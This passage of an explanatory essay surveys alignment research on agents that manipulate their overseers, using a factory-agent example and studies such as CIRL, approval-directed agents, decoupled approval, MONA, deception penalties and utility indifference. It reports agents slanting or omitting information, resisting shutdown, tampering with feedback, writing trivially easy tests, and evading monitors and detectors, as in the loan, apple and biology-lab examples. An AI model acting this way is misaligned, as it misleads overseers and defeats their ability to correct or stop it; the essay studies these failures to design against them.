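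The result most relevant to manipulation is that extra information can worsen the decisions of a human who doesn't ask *why* the AI has brought a decision to them. The AI could therefore have an incentive to tell them less. Suppose the factory boiler is making a noise that usually means danger, but the agent has inspected the boiler and knows the noise is harmless. If the directors hear about the noise and ignore the inspection, they will suspend production for nothing. An agent that cares about the public's supply of vaccines has a reason to leave the noise out of its report. On Strudler's test this might not count as manipulation, because the directors would still approve if they understood everything. But the agent would also leave out the noise if its inspection had missed a crack, and then the directors would have no chance to catch the mistake.

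### Wrong about what people's reactions mean

An agent has to start with some assumptions about what people might want and how their behaviour reveals it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets these assumptions wrong. In its example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. The agent learns which kind of user it has from the user's instructions. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus. The faulty agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the user says.

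In the 5 per cent of cases where the agent is faulty and the user is of the second kind, the result is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the best result in any other case is 2, no instructions from the user can make the agent worth having. A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it, because by its own calculation shutting down is always worse. More evidence doesn't help either, because the faulty agent can learn exactly which kind of user it has and still draw the wrong conclusion.

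The theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume that the agent reasons from a correct account of what people might value. Carey regards this as a serious weakness, since a shutdown button is meant to work when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the button, the user can again get a positive expected value, of 0.9. But the faulty agent then has a reason to avoid situations where the user can press the button, and persuading the user not to press it would serve the same purpose. Neth makes a related point about the agent's starting probabilities. CIRL was attractive because designers would not have to write down exactly what people value, but writing down the right probabilities over what people might value may be just as hard.

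Soares and colleagues anticipated this problem. In a deliberately simple example, they imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to be able to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. Instead, the agent tries to learn from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and it resists being turned off because it would then have to stop drugging them. It is uncertain only about how best to satisfy people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it treats the programmers' objections as dissatisfaction that a larger dose would relieve.

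A goal of giving people what they want, rather than making them feel satisfied, would rule out drugging people who don't want drugs, but it could still reward the agent for changing what they want. Neth notes that Rob might have an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but sets this possibility aside. The off-switch game leaves it out too, because the value of the plan is fixed before the agent does anything. Suppose instead that the agent can get people who would have hated the plan to like it, and that its goal counts the wishes they end up with. The plan is then always worth +10, twice what the agent would expect from deferring to perfectly informed directors, and people's approval of it would be sincere. Designers could remove this incentive by having the agent go by the wishes people had at the start, but it would then also disregard every later change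 of mind, including those it didn't cause.

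## Rewarding approval and penalising manipulation

The factory agent's utility function includes neither approval nor a penalty for manipulation, so a designer could try adding either. Adding approval looks like the easier fix, since it gives the agent a reason to care what the directors think.

Suppose the agent gets an extra *w* units of utility whenever the board approves, and nothing else about the choice between a plain and a slanted report changes. The agent now slants the report when

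*δ*(*V* − *S* + *w*) > (*q* + *δ*)*k*.

An agent that values the board's approval in this sense values a favourable vote however it comes about, so the new term falls on the left side, with the gains from manipulation. If approval is worth 50 units in itself, the agent's advantage from slanting the report rises from 9.1 units in the original example to 14.1, and the output it would give up to slant the report rises from 11.1 units to 16.7. It would also slant the report in a quarter with no steel, when the verdict makes no difference to output and the original agent had nothing to gain.

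### Three things that "approval" could mean

The formula assumes that the agent wants the approval it actually receives. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes an alternative based on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a utility function stored in its memory has a reason to edit the function to raise that output. The usual solution is to have the agent score every plan, including editing the function, with its current function. Editing then scores badly because it does not increase what the current function measures. Demski suggested doing the same with a person. An agent that maximises a human's evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human, but if it scores its plans by what the human would say *now*, brainwashing scores badly, because people who have not been brainwashed generally object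 to it.

A third possibility is to have the agent care only about approval of its present action, not later approval. The three targets give different results at the factory. Suppose the directors rate the agent's actions from 0 to 10. They would give a plain report 6. They would give a slanted report 8 if it misled them, but 2 if they understood beforehand what it would leave out. The agent could also spend a quarter doing favours for the chairman. The directors would rate that quarter 3, compared with 5 for ordinary work, but the favours would add 2 points to the agent's rating in each of the next ten quarters. If the directors understood the purpose of the favours beforehand, they would give them 1.

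| What the agent maximises | Slanted or plain report? | Favours or ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|
| All the approval it receives, now and later | Slanted (8 against 6) | Favours (3 + 20 against 5) |
| What the directors would say beforehand, with the plan explained | Plain (2 against 6) | Ordinary work (1 against 5) |
| Approval received for the present action only | Slanted (8 against 6) | Ordinary work (3 against 5) |

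Limiting the agent to its present action therefore stops it from acting now to influence later verdicts, but does not stop it from taking an action that corrupts the verdict on that same action. Asking the directors before the agent acts addresses both problems, provided that the agent can find out what they would say.

### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) proposed building an agent around a prediction of this kind. The agent, Arthur, has an overseer called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything in reality, so he can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur's estimates can assume that Hugh has hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants.

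The words "at length" matter because Hugh's first reaction may be a poor guide. A short post, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, explains the idea with the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose network immediately suggests a chess move, though the program often finds a better one after a long search. Similarly, Arthur should choose the next action that Hugh would want after thinking at length.

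The ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is about −9, so Arthur stops.

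Christiano argues that mistakes in such a design do limited damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it. The design's drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so a brilliant chess move that Hugh would never understand gets a low rating.

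The protection against manipulation weakens when Arthur has to learn what "Hugh's rating" means from examples. In that version, Hugh enters ratings after the event, and Arthur predicts what he will enter. Christiano says Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these ratings, but adds that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects itself to do. If Arthur expects to mislead Hugh, it can also expect Hugh, once misled, to rate the deception highly, and that prediction gives Arthur a reason to mislead him.

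Even a rating given in advance can be corrupted, because Hugh has to learn what the proposed action is. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* considers a system whose overseer reviews a small fraction of its actions before it takes them. The highest-rated action might be one the overseer misunderstands, or one whose supporting argument exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the proposal might compromise the overseer's computer. The factory agent could likewise slant its proposal even if its report were honest.

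Christiano didn't think these dangers were fatal. The overseer judges actions rather than every possible future, which leaves less room for mischief. The overseer can also ask a comparably capable AI system for the strongest objections to a proposal. The agent's internal steps could be approval-directed too, so that it wouldn't look for ways to exploit Hugh, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Christiano still said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

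Byrnes raises two difficulties. First, a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so a hard-working AI system would need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can provide that many, so a learned imitation of the human has to, and it will sometimes be wrong. Second, the imitation can't reliably judge plans that the human doesn't understand. For example, the overseer has no idea whether the agent should investigate "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. Christiano hoped to raise the overseer's ability in stages, with each agent helping to oversee a more capable successor, but Byrnes doubts that the proposed methods would work.

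### Asking about one action while taking another

DeepMind researchers turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, started from the observation that an agent in ordinary training always receives feedback on the action it has just taken. If the action distorts the feedback, the agent never sees an undistorted score for it. Write *A*(*x*) for the overseer's real opinion of action *x*, and *C*(*x*) for the amount by which taking *x* inflates the score. The agent learns to maximise

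*A*(*x*) + *C*(*x*),

so it prefers a distorting action whenever the extra inflation exceeds the real approval it loses.

In *decoupled approval*, the agent takes one action and asks the overseer to rate another, chosen independently of the first. Suppose the directors think ordinary work deserves 5 and flattering the chairman deserves 3, but flattery adds 3 points to every rating they give that day. In ordinary training, the agent is rated on the action it took, so flattery scores 6 against 5 for ordinary work, and the agent learns to flatter. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and flatters the chairman on a fifth of days, flattery raises the average rating of both actions by 0.6. Ordinary work then averages 5.6 and flattery 3.6, so the agent learns that ordinary work is better.

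Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. They stored its feedback as the distance between two blocks in that world, so the agent could change the feedback by moving them. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
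| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use the same learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, tampering fell from 26 to 12 per cent. Much of the improvement came from short-sightedness rather than decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their present action moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't look for them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, with little loss of performance. But the approval came from a neural network that could already do the task, so the experiment didn't test approval from fallible people.

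The method also assumes that a distortion affects every rating equally, as flattery does in the example. But a slanted report mainly improves the rating of slanted reports. Suppose a slanted report deserves a 2 and a plain one deserves a 6, and that whenever the agent submits a slanted report, the directors rate slanting 6 points too high but still rate plain reports correctly. If the agent slants a fifth of the time, slanting gets an average rating of 3.2, which is lower than the plain report's 6. If it slants more than two-thirds of the time, slanting gets the higher average rating. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that decoupling still works if the agent rarely takes them, but they didn't prove it.

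### Short horizons

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focused on the short-sighted part of the design. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later. The agent can carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The agent learns to take a first step towards a distant goal only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

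The main test of MONA on an agent that influences its own evaluation used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Flash received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution, and another model graded the tests for correctness. Flash then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained both steps on the total reward, while MONA used the same grades but trained each step only on that step's reward.

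With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model gained nothing from making the second step easier, so its measured reward was lower and its score on the separate tests was higher. This pattern held over ten training runs of each kind.

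In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality, but less accurate than the ordinarily trained model's.

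At the factory, a short horizon would remove the reason to let the manuals go out of date to become indispensable in five years, but not the reason to slant this quarter's report. Farquhar and colleagues prove both points with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables an agent could gain by controlling. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by controlling later states and rewards, but it can still gain by controlling the approval of its present action, for example by making a human rater expect good results from it. They recommend adding other safeguards against single-step manipulation. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that already had long-term goals from some other source might still pursue them.

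How much performance an agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval reflects the true long-run value of each step under the best possible plan, a short-sighted agent does as well as a far-sighted one. If it reflects how well an expert would do after that step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who can't see why a step is good won't reward it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which MONA would have had great difficulty producing. AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and top players first took it for a blunder.

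Letting the overseer wait to see the results would recover such moves, but it would also restore the incentive to manipulate. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step *seems* good, without seeing how it turns out.

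Imperfect approval may be harder to learn from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited a third experiment from the original work, a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score with two. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned approximation. The best version never cheated either, but did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Much of this failure may be due to lack of practice, since Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, against about a million originally. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has hardly learned the task has had little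 chance to learn to cheat.

### Approval when nobody is watching

People, for example, care about approval without always trying to manufacture it. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, attributes this to an innate signal in the brain called "Approval Reward", which makes it feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. The signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes argues that it then spreads to situations where the other person is absent and their reaction is only imagined, so someone might take pride in following a rule that nobody could catch them breaking.

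Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents applies this to deception. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and is sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later. But as soon as Alex thinks of it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad while he is still deciding. The imagined Hugh has the same role as the directors who rate a plan beforehand. Alex's wish for approval therefore counts against the trick, though other motives may still outweigh it.

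Byrnes thinks that rewarding a machine whenever someone sees it behaving well would produce a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive streak. Because the reward arrives when a person notices good behaviour, the machine would learn to value being noticed, and it would lose no reward by breaking a rule in secret. Approval Reward differs, on Byrnes's account, because it responds to the thought itself, and the brain can't conceal a plan from its own reward system.

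This is also why Byrnes doubts that a standard utility maximiser could contain Approval Reward. Such an agent's desires concern outcomes, and it judges a desire by what the desire will lead to. If it values parts, it endorses its desire for parts and tries to keep it, because the desire leads to more parts. A person, however, can want a cigarette and wish they didn't, because the people they admire would think better of them without the craving. This requires something that evaluates the desire apart from its results. Byrnes suggests that either other people or the agent's own reward system could do this, if they could read the agent's mind. In humans the reward system does most of this, but other people do a little of it too, since few people hide their intentions perfectly.

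"Cannot" may be too strong as a matter of definition. If outcomes include the agent's own thoughts, a utility function can assign a low value to any history in which the agent planned to deceive someone. An agent with this utility function might behave like Alex in a particular case. But it would protect its dislike of planning deception against change, like any other part of its goal, whereas Alex might be glad to revise his standards if Hugh gave him a good reason. This difference matters to overseers who expect to correct the agent later.

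Byrnes doesn't offer Approval Reward as a solution. Nobody knows exactly how it works in the brain or how to program it, and a machine would not grow up in a human body among people. Byrnes has "strong concerns" that it would fail in a very capable system. Even in people, it also produces a desire to impress real people in the future, which restores the ordinary incentive to manipulate. Today's language models show some of the same behaviour. Byrnes thinks this is because they imitate people, but he takes no position on whether it would last as they became more capable.

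Readers raised further doubts. One asked whether an artificial agent might modify its internal judge, which people can't easily do. Another, commenting on the 2025 essay, had apparently come close to doing this by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. They then began to feel pride in selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the mechanism could fail, since an agent that can choose whom to imagine can choose someone easy to please. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that nothing corrects an imagined judge that drifts away from what is actually good. Another suggested that many copies of an AI system might seek one another's approval instead of people's. Byrnes replied to such worries that the post described a case worth understanding and did not propose a plan.

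### Penalties for deception

The designer could leave approval out and instead add the missing objection to manipulation, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility whenever it deceives the board. (This differs from giving honesty strict priority over output, which no number of parts could outweigh.)

Suppose the slanted report contains a false statement about the safety guards, and the designer sets a penalty of 20 units for false statements. The report's expected utility falls from 89.1 to 69.1, below the plain report's 80. But the agent can also write a report that is entirely true but doesn't mention the guards. Say this report takes 2 units of output to prepare and has an 88 per cent chance of approval. Its expected utility is 0.88 × 98 = 86.2, which is above the plain report's 80, and even a penalty of 20,000 units wouldn't lower it because the report contains no false statements.

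Soares and colleagues made this objection when they introduced corrigibility. An agent that believes its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has a reason to make them think it already has that goal. A penalty for deception encourages it to search for unusual ways to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think the search is a mistake even if the programmers expect it to fail, because nobody should build a machine that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

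The apple-collecting experiment is a small example of such a search. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering, penalised the agent according to the detector's estimate, and ended any episode in which that estimate passed 50 per cent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector, and in 46 per cent of episodes it did so without setting the detector off.

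The penalty did work on the agent trained on true rewards, which couldn't gain from tampering. Adding the detector reduced its disturbances of the blocks from 6 to 2 per cent. The researchers concluded that penalties work best when combined with a method, such as decoupling, that doesn't reward the tampering the detector misses.

The loan experiment shows that a model can evade a monitor, but not that the penalty caused it to do so. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to convey nationality through tone. But Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

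### "Deep Deceptiveness"

A designer might reply that modern systems learn concepts from examples, so a penalty doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that training against deception can fail even if the system learns to recognise deceptive thoughts and stop them.

Soares tells a story, which he calls fanciful, about an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its training has left it with an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The system notices that long instructions cause delays. This happens because human operators read them, but the mechanism stops any line of thought about how to avoid review. The system treats these stops as a fault and tries a general technique that has worked before, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network, solve it there and translate the answer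 back. The operators become points in the network, and their tendency to check instructions becomes a number on one of its lines. The solution is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The instructions get past the operators, and the mechanism does not trigger because it was never trained on abstract networks.

None of the steps is deceptive by itself, and a designer couldn't forbid them without crippling the system's ability to solve problems. Soares thinks the underlying difficulty is the fact that deceiving the operators serves the system's aims. A more capable system has more ways to discover and use that fact. He allows for two solutions. Designers can arrange things so that deception wouldn't serve the system's aims, or they can ensure that the system never puts its thoughts together in a way that exploits the fact that it does. He thinks the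 second would take a far better understanding of the system's mind than people who recommend penalties seem to expect.

Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, thought that most people who want honest AI systems hope to train them to report their thoughts faithfully, which goes beyond penalising lies. He also asked why a system would take such an elaborate detour when something more mundane might get round the mechanism. Soares replied that researchers at major laboratories had proposed just penalising deception, and that honest reporting faces a similar problem, because a system may understand its own reasoning but not care to report it. He conceded that the question about the detour was fair.

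The story is a stronger argument against an aversion that blocks thoughts than against an objection in the utility function. An expected-utility maximiser scores a plan by its forecast consequences, wherever the plan came from. If its utility function counts "the operators didn't check the instructions because of my timing" as a loss, the network's solution scores badly once the agent works out how that solution would affect the operators. To prevent that, the translation would also have to hide the consequence from the agent's final evaluation. This could happen in a system that doesn't trace how its plans affect people, but such a system isn't applying its whole utility function.

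### When a learned concept would be enough

The remaining question is whether the utility function can define manipulation without leaving gaps that the agent would exploit. A definition based on effects has an advantage over a list of acts because it can cover methods that nobody thought to list. Noggle's Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, would cover both a false statement and a new method of misleading the directors. It would not cover cutting the cable to the main switch or becoming indispensable, so those would need separate penalties.

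Some harms are easy to rule out. Christiano's *Act based agents* points out that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Manipulation is harder to rule out because philosophers still disagree about where it begins, and a maximiser tends to choose actions near a disputed boundary if those have the highest expected utility of the actions still allowed.

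Suppose the agent has learned a concept that scores each report from 0 (certainly honest) to 1 (certainly manipulative), and that it loses 1,000 units multiplied by the score. The slanted report's advantage was 9.1 units, so the agent will still send it if it scores less than 0.0091 above the plain report. The concept's average accuracy therefore matters less than the lowest score it gives to any manipulation that works. Making the penalty ten times as large shrinks the margin to 0.0009, but small scoring errors can then deter the agent from sending honest reports. If the concept wrongly gives a plain report a score of 0.01, the agent loses 100 units by sending it, more than the 80 it expects to gain, and would do better to say nothing.

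The agent must also apply the concept to its own forecasts. If it loses utility only when an external detector responds, it can gain by deceiving or disabling the detector, as the apple-collecting agent did. If it dislikes misleading the directors, fooling a detector doesn't reduce the utility it loses by misleading them. The agent could also dislike searching for loopholes. Alex doesn't look for tricks that Hugh has forgotten to forbid, because the imagined Hugh would object to the search. An agent with a concept this broad would avoid the problem that Soares and colleagues raise about such searches, but nothing in the design guarantees that training would produce one.

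Overseers can also make deception less useful, partly achieving Soares's first solution, so that the concept of manipulation doesn't have to be as accurate. Once the agent has repaired the safety guards, slanting the report gains it only 0.93 units. With the original penalty of 1,000, the agent then benefits from slanting the report only if the slanted version scores less than 0.00093 higher for manipulation than an honest one, about a tenth of the earlier margin. The same imperfect concept could fail to deter an agent with a great deal to hide but be good enough to deter one whose honest report would probably succeed.

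## Making the agent indifferent to the overseers' decision

A penalty for manipulation leaves the agent with a reason to prefer one decision by the overseers over the other. *Utility indifference* is meant to remove that reason. The designer compensates the agent so that it expects the same utility whatever the overseers decide, and therefore gains nothing by changing their decision.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. This is little protection if the system can take control of the explosives or the person. But suppose the system valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. Seizing the explosives would then gain it nothing and add a step that could go wrong, so it would probably defect without seizing them, and the explosives would still work. To arrange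 this, the designers would only need to be able to adjust the system's utility function, not understand its goals.

### The compensation

Write *N*(*r*) for the output the factory agent expects if it sends report *r* and the board approves, and *S*(*r*) for the utility it expects if it sends *r* and the board suspends the factory. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility after a suspension includes an extra amount

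*C*(*r*) = *N*(*r*) − *S*(*r*).

The first term is a bonus for the output the agent would have expected with approval, which takes away its reason to prevent a suspension. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from being suspended, which takes away its reason to cause one. If the chance of approval is *p*, the report is worth

*pN*(*r*) + (1 − *p*)(*S*(*r*) + *N*(*r*) − *S*(*r*)) = *N*(*r*).

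The chance of approval has dropped out. Nobody hands over any parts, since the compensation exists only in the agent's utility function.

In the earlier example, slanting the report gained the agent 9.1 units. With compensation, the plain report is worth its full output of 100 and the slanted one 99, so the agent reports plainly. It would do the same even if slanting made approval certain. It still stops when told to, because the compensation depends only on the report it has already sent. After a suspension, nothing it does can change the compensation, so it does whatever scores best as a shutdown.

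*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a casino game that works the same way. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin decides which one the gambler gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler should put all $100 in the red box and ignore the coin. Similarly, Soares and colleagues prove that before the verdict, a compensated agent acts exactly as an agent with the same ordinary goal would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

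Some simple learning algorithms come close to indifference without any compensation. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, summarises work on this by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. A Q-learning agent values a situation by the best situation it could reach next. Even when people interrupt it, it values situations as if it would always be free to take the best action, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. A SARSA agent, which learns from the rewards it actually received, can learn to avoid them, though a small change to the algorithm prevents this. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that agents cannot modify themselves, which leaves out much of the difficulty.

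### What an indifferent agent neglects

An agent that acts as if approval were certain does not prepare for a suspension. Suppose the factory agent is writing control software for new presses. Code that halts the presses when the board orders a suspension would use 0.1 units of output. Without that code, the presses would run on unattended after a suspension, which the designers have scored at −1,000. The agent leaves the code out because it expects 100 units without it and 99.9 with it, whether or not the board orders a suspension. The loss of 1,000 doesn't change this, because the compensation after a suspension rises by enough to cancel it.

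Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however bad the result. They conclude that an indifferent agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make sure the systems it builds obey shutdown commands, or to preserve its own ability to shut down when it rewrites its code. The pedagogical guide describes an AI system that coordinates drones around the world. Its designers can give a low score to a shutdown in which the drones fall out of the sky, but the system will not give up anything beforehand to make a safe landing possible.

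The agent also takes bad gambles. Say a customer offers a contract that adds 1 unit if the factory delivers and takes away 500 if the board suspends it. With a 20 per cent chance of suspension, signing loses 99.2 units on average, but the compensated agent signs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain this kind of behaviour with a coin. If an agent's reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, just as if it were sure of tails. They call this "effective disbelief" and treat it as a tool, since a designer may sometimes want an agent to act as if an event could never happen. It is a poor tool for an agent whose overseers may really stop it. Soares and colleagues credit Armstrong with another version of indifference that avoids the failure to preserve shutdown, but it still leads to bad gambles.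 (That version appears in Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which deals with agents that would otherwise manipulate the process by which people teach them values.)

The agent also has no reason to keep its overseers informed. If the gauge that sends press temperatures to the boardroom breaks, and mending it would use 0.1 units of output, the agent leaves it broken. It won't correct a director who has misread the accounts unless doing so uses no output, and even then it is indifferent between correcting the director and saying nothing.

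Indifference also removes a reason for honest work. The original agent could gain by putting the safety guards back on the presses, because that made the board more likely to approve. A compensated agent compares only the 95 units it could make with the guards and the 100 it could make without them, so it leaves them off. The board can no longer influence the agent by rewarding good work with approval. Designers who use indifference therefore have to put everything they want from the agent into its ordinary goal, including the safety of the press operators.

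### When news arrives

The compensation equals what the agent expected at a particular time, and expectations change. The pedagogical guide illustrates the problem with another casino game. The attendant tosses a coin, covers it with a cloth, and puts $100 in a blue box if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless someone presses a button within five minutes, which switches the prize to a red box. The blue box is worth $50 on average, so the attendant puts $50 in the red one, and the gambler has no reason to care about the button. Then the attendant removes the cloth. If the coin shows tails, the gambler now wants the button pressed, and if it shows heads, the gambler wants to stop anyone from pressing it.

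Suppose the news is whether the factory's steel for the quarter will arrive. The chance is even, and an approved factory makes 100 units with the steel and nothing without it. At the start of the quarter, the designers set the value of a suspension at 50 units. If the steel arrives, approval is worth 50 units more than suspension, and slanting the report gains the agent 4.1 units, using the earlier figures. If it doesn't arrive, suspension is worth 50 units more than approval, so the agent gains 10 units from an alarming report that lowers the chance of approval from 80 to 60 per cent.

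Recalculating the compensation after the news would restore indifference from then on, but the agent may object, as Arbital explains. An agent that judges the future by its present compensation does not want later versions of itself to use a different figure. If the designers instead write all the future recalculations into the utility function at the start, the agent expects compensation for anything it makes worse in the case where people stop it, so it goes back to neglecting its shutdown mechanism.

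Soares and colleagues found a further problem, which arises when the agent learns the overseers' decision at the same time as other news about its prospects. In their example, an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. But it can first build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility *given that nobody presses the button* is 10. The agent is compensated by that amount if the button is pressed, so it expects 10 however the coin lands. It therefore prefers to build the arm, as if committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news.

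The factory agent could do the same by arranging for an alarming report to reach the directors whenever the steel fails to arrive. If the report always persuades them to suspend the factory, the board approves only in good quarters, and the agent's expected utility doubles from 50 to 100 even though the factory makes no more parts. Compensation has made the agent indifferent to how often the board approves, but not to which quarters it approves. If the directors tended to suspend the factory in its best quarters, because they suspected that such high output meant missing guards, the agent would also gain by manipulating them to approve in those quarters.

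### Drawing the incentive

All these problems concern what the agent's action affects and how the effects reach its utility, which a *causal influence diagram* makes easier to see. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The diagram has three kinds of node: a decision (the recommendation), a utility (the person's fitness), and chance events (the person's physical activity and the step count on their fitness tracker). An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

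A simple diagram of the factory has these arrows:

- report → directors' beliefs → verdict → output
- report → staff on the production line → output
- price of steel → output

The report is the decision, and output is the utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask which nodes an agent might use its decision to control. They say that it has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if, whenever it acts optimally, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

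E[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*].

Here *U*(*X*_d) is the utility that would result if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. Suppose an agent with no compensation chooses between the plain and the slanted report. It slants the report and expects 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 units. If the directors instead voted as they would have after a plain report, but the factory still lost the staff time spent on slanting, the agent would expect 0.8 × 99 = 79.2 units. The figures differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict.

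The graphical test doesn't require any numbers. An instrumental incentive to control *X* is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through *X* to the utility. The factory diagram has such a path through the directors' beliefs and the verdict, so the agent may have an incentive to control both. The agent would benefit from cheaper steel, but no path leads from its report to the steel price, so it has no instrumental incentive to control the price. If the designers gave the agent an approval term, they would add another arrow directly from the verdict to the utility.

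If no path exists, the agent has no such incentive, whatever the figures are. A path shows only that some set of figures would produce an incentive, and the actual ones may not. In a quarter with no steel, for instance, the path through the verdict remains but the stake is zero. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, and it is only as accurate as the designer's knowledge of what causes what.

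A designer could break the path through the verdict in the factory itself. If the directors never read the report, the agent can't influence them, but it can't inform them either. If the verdict has no effect on output, the agent has no reason to care about it, but the board has no power. The other option is to leave the factory alone and change what the agent optimises, so that its score ignores this path. Everitt and colleagues suggest such a change for a system that recommends posts to readers and is rewarded for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change readers' opinions, since more emotional readers may be more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the readers' original preferences. Changing readers' opinions would then no longer affect its score, but it would still have a reason to recommend posts that they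 would originally have liked.

### Scoring actions as if they could not affect the verdict

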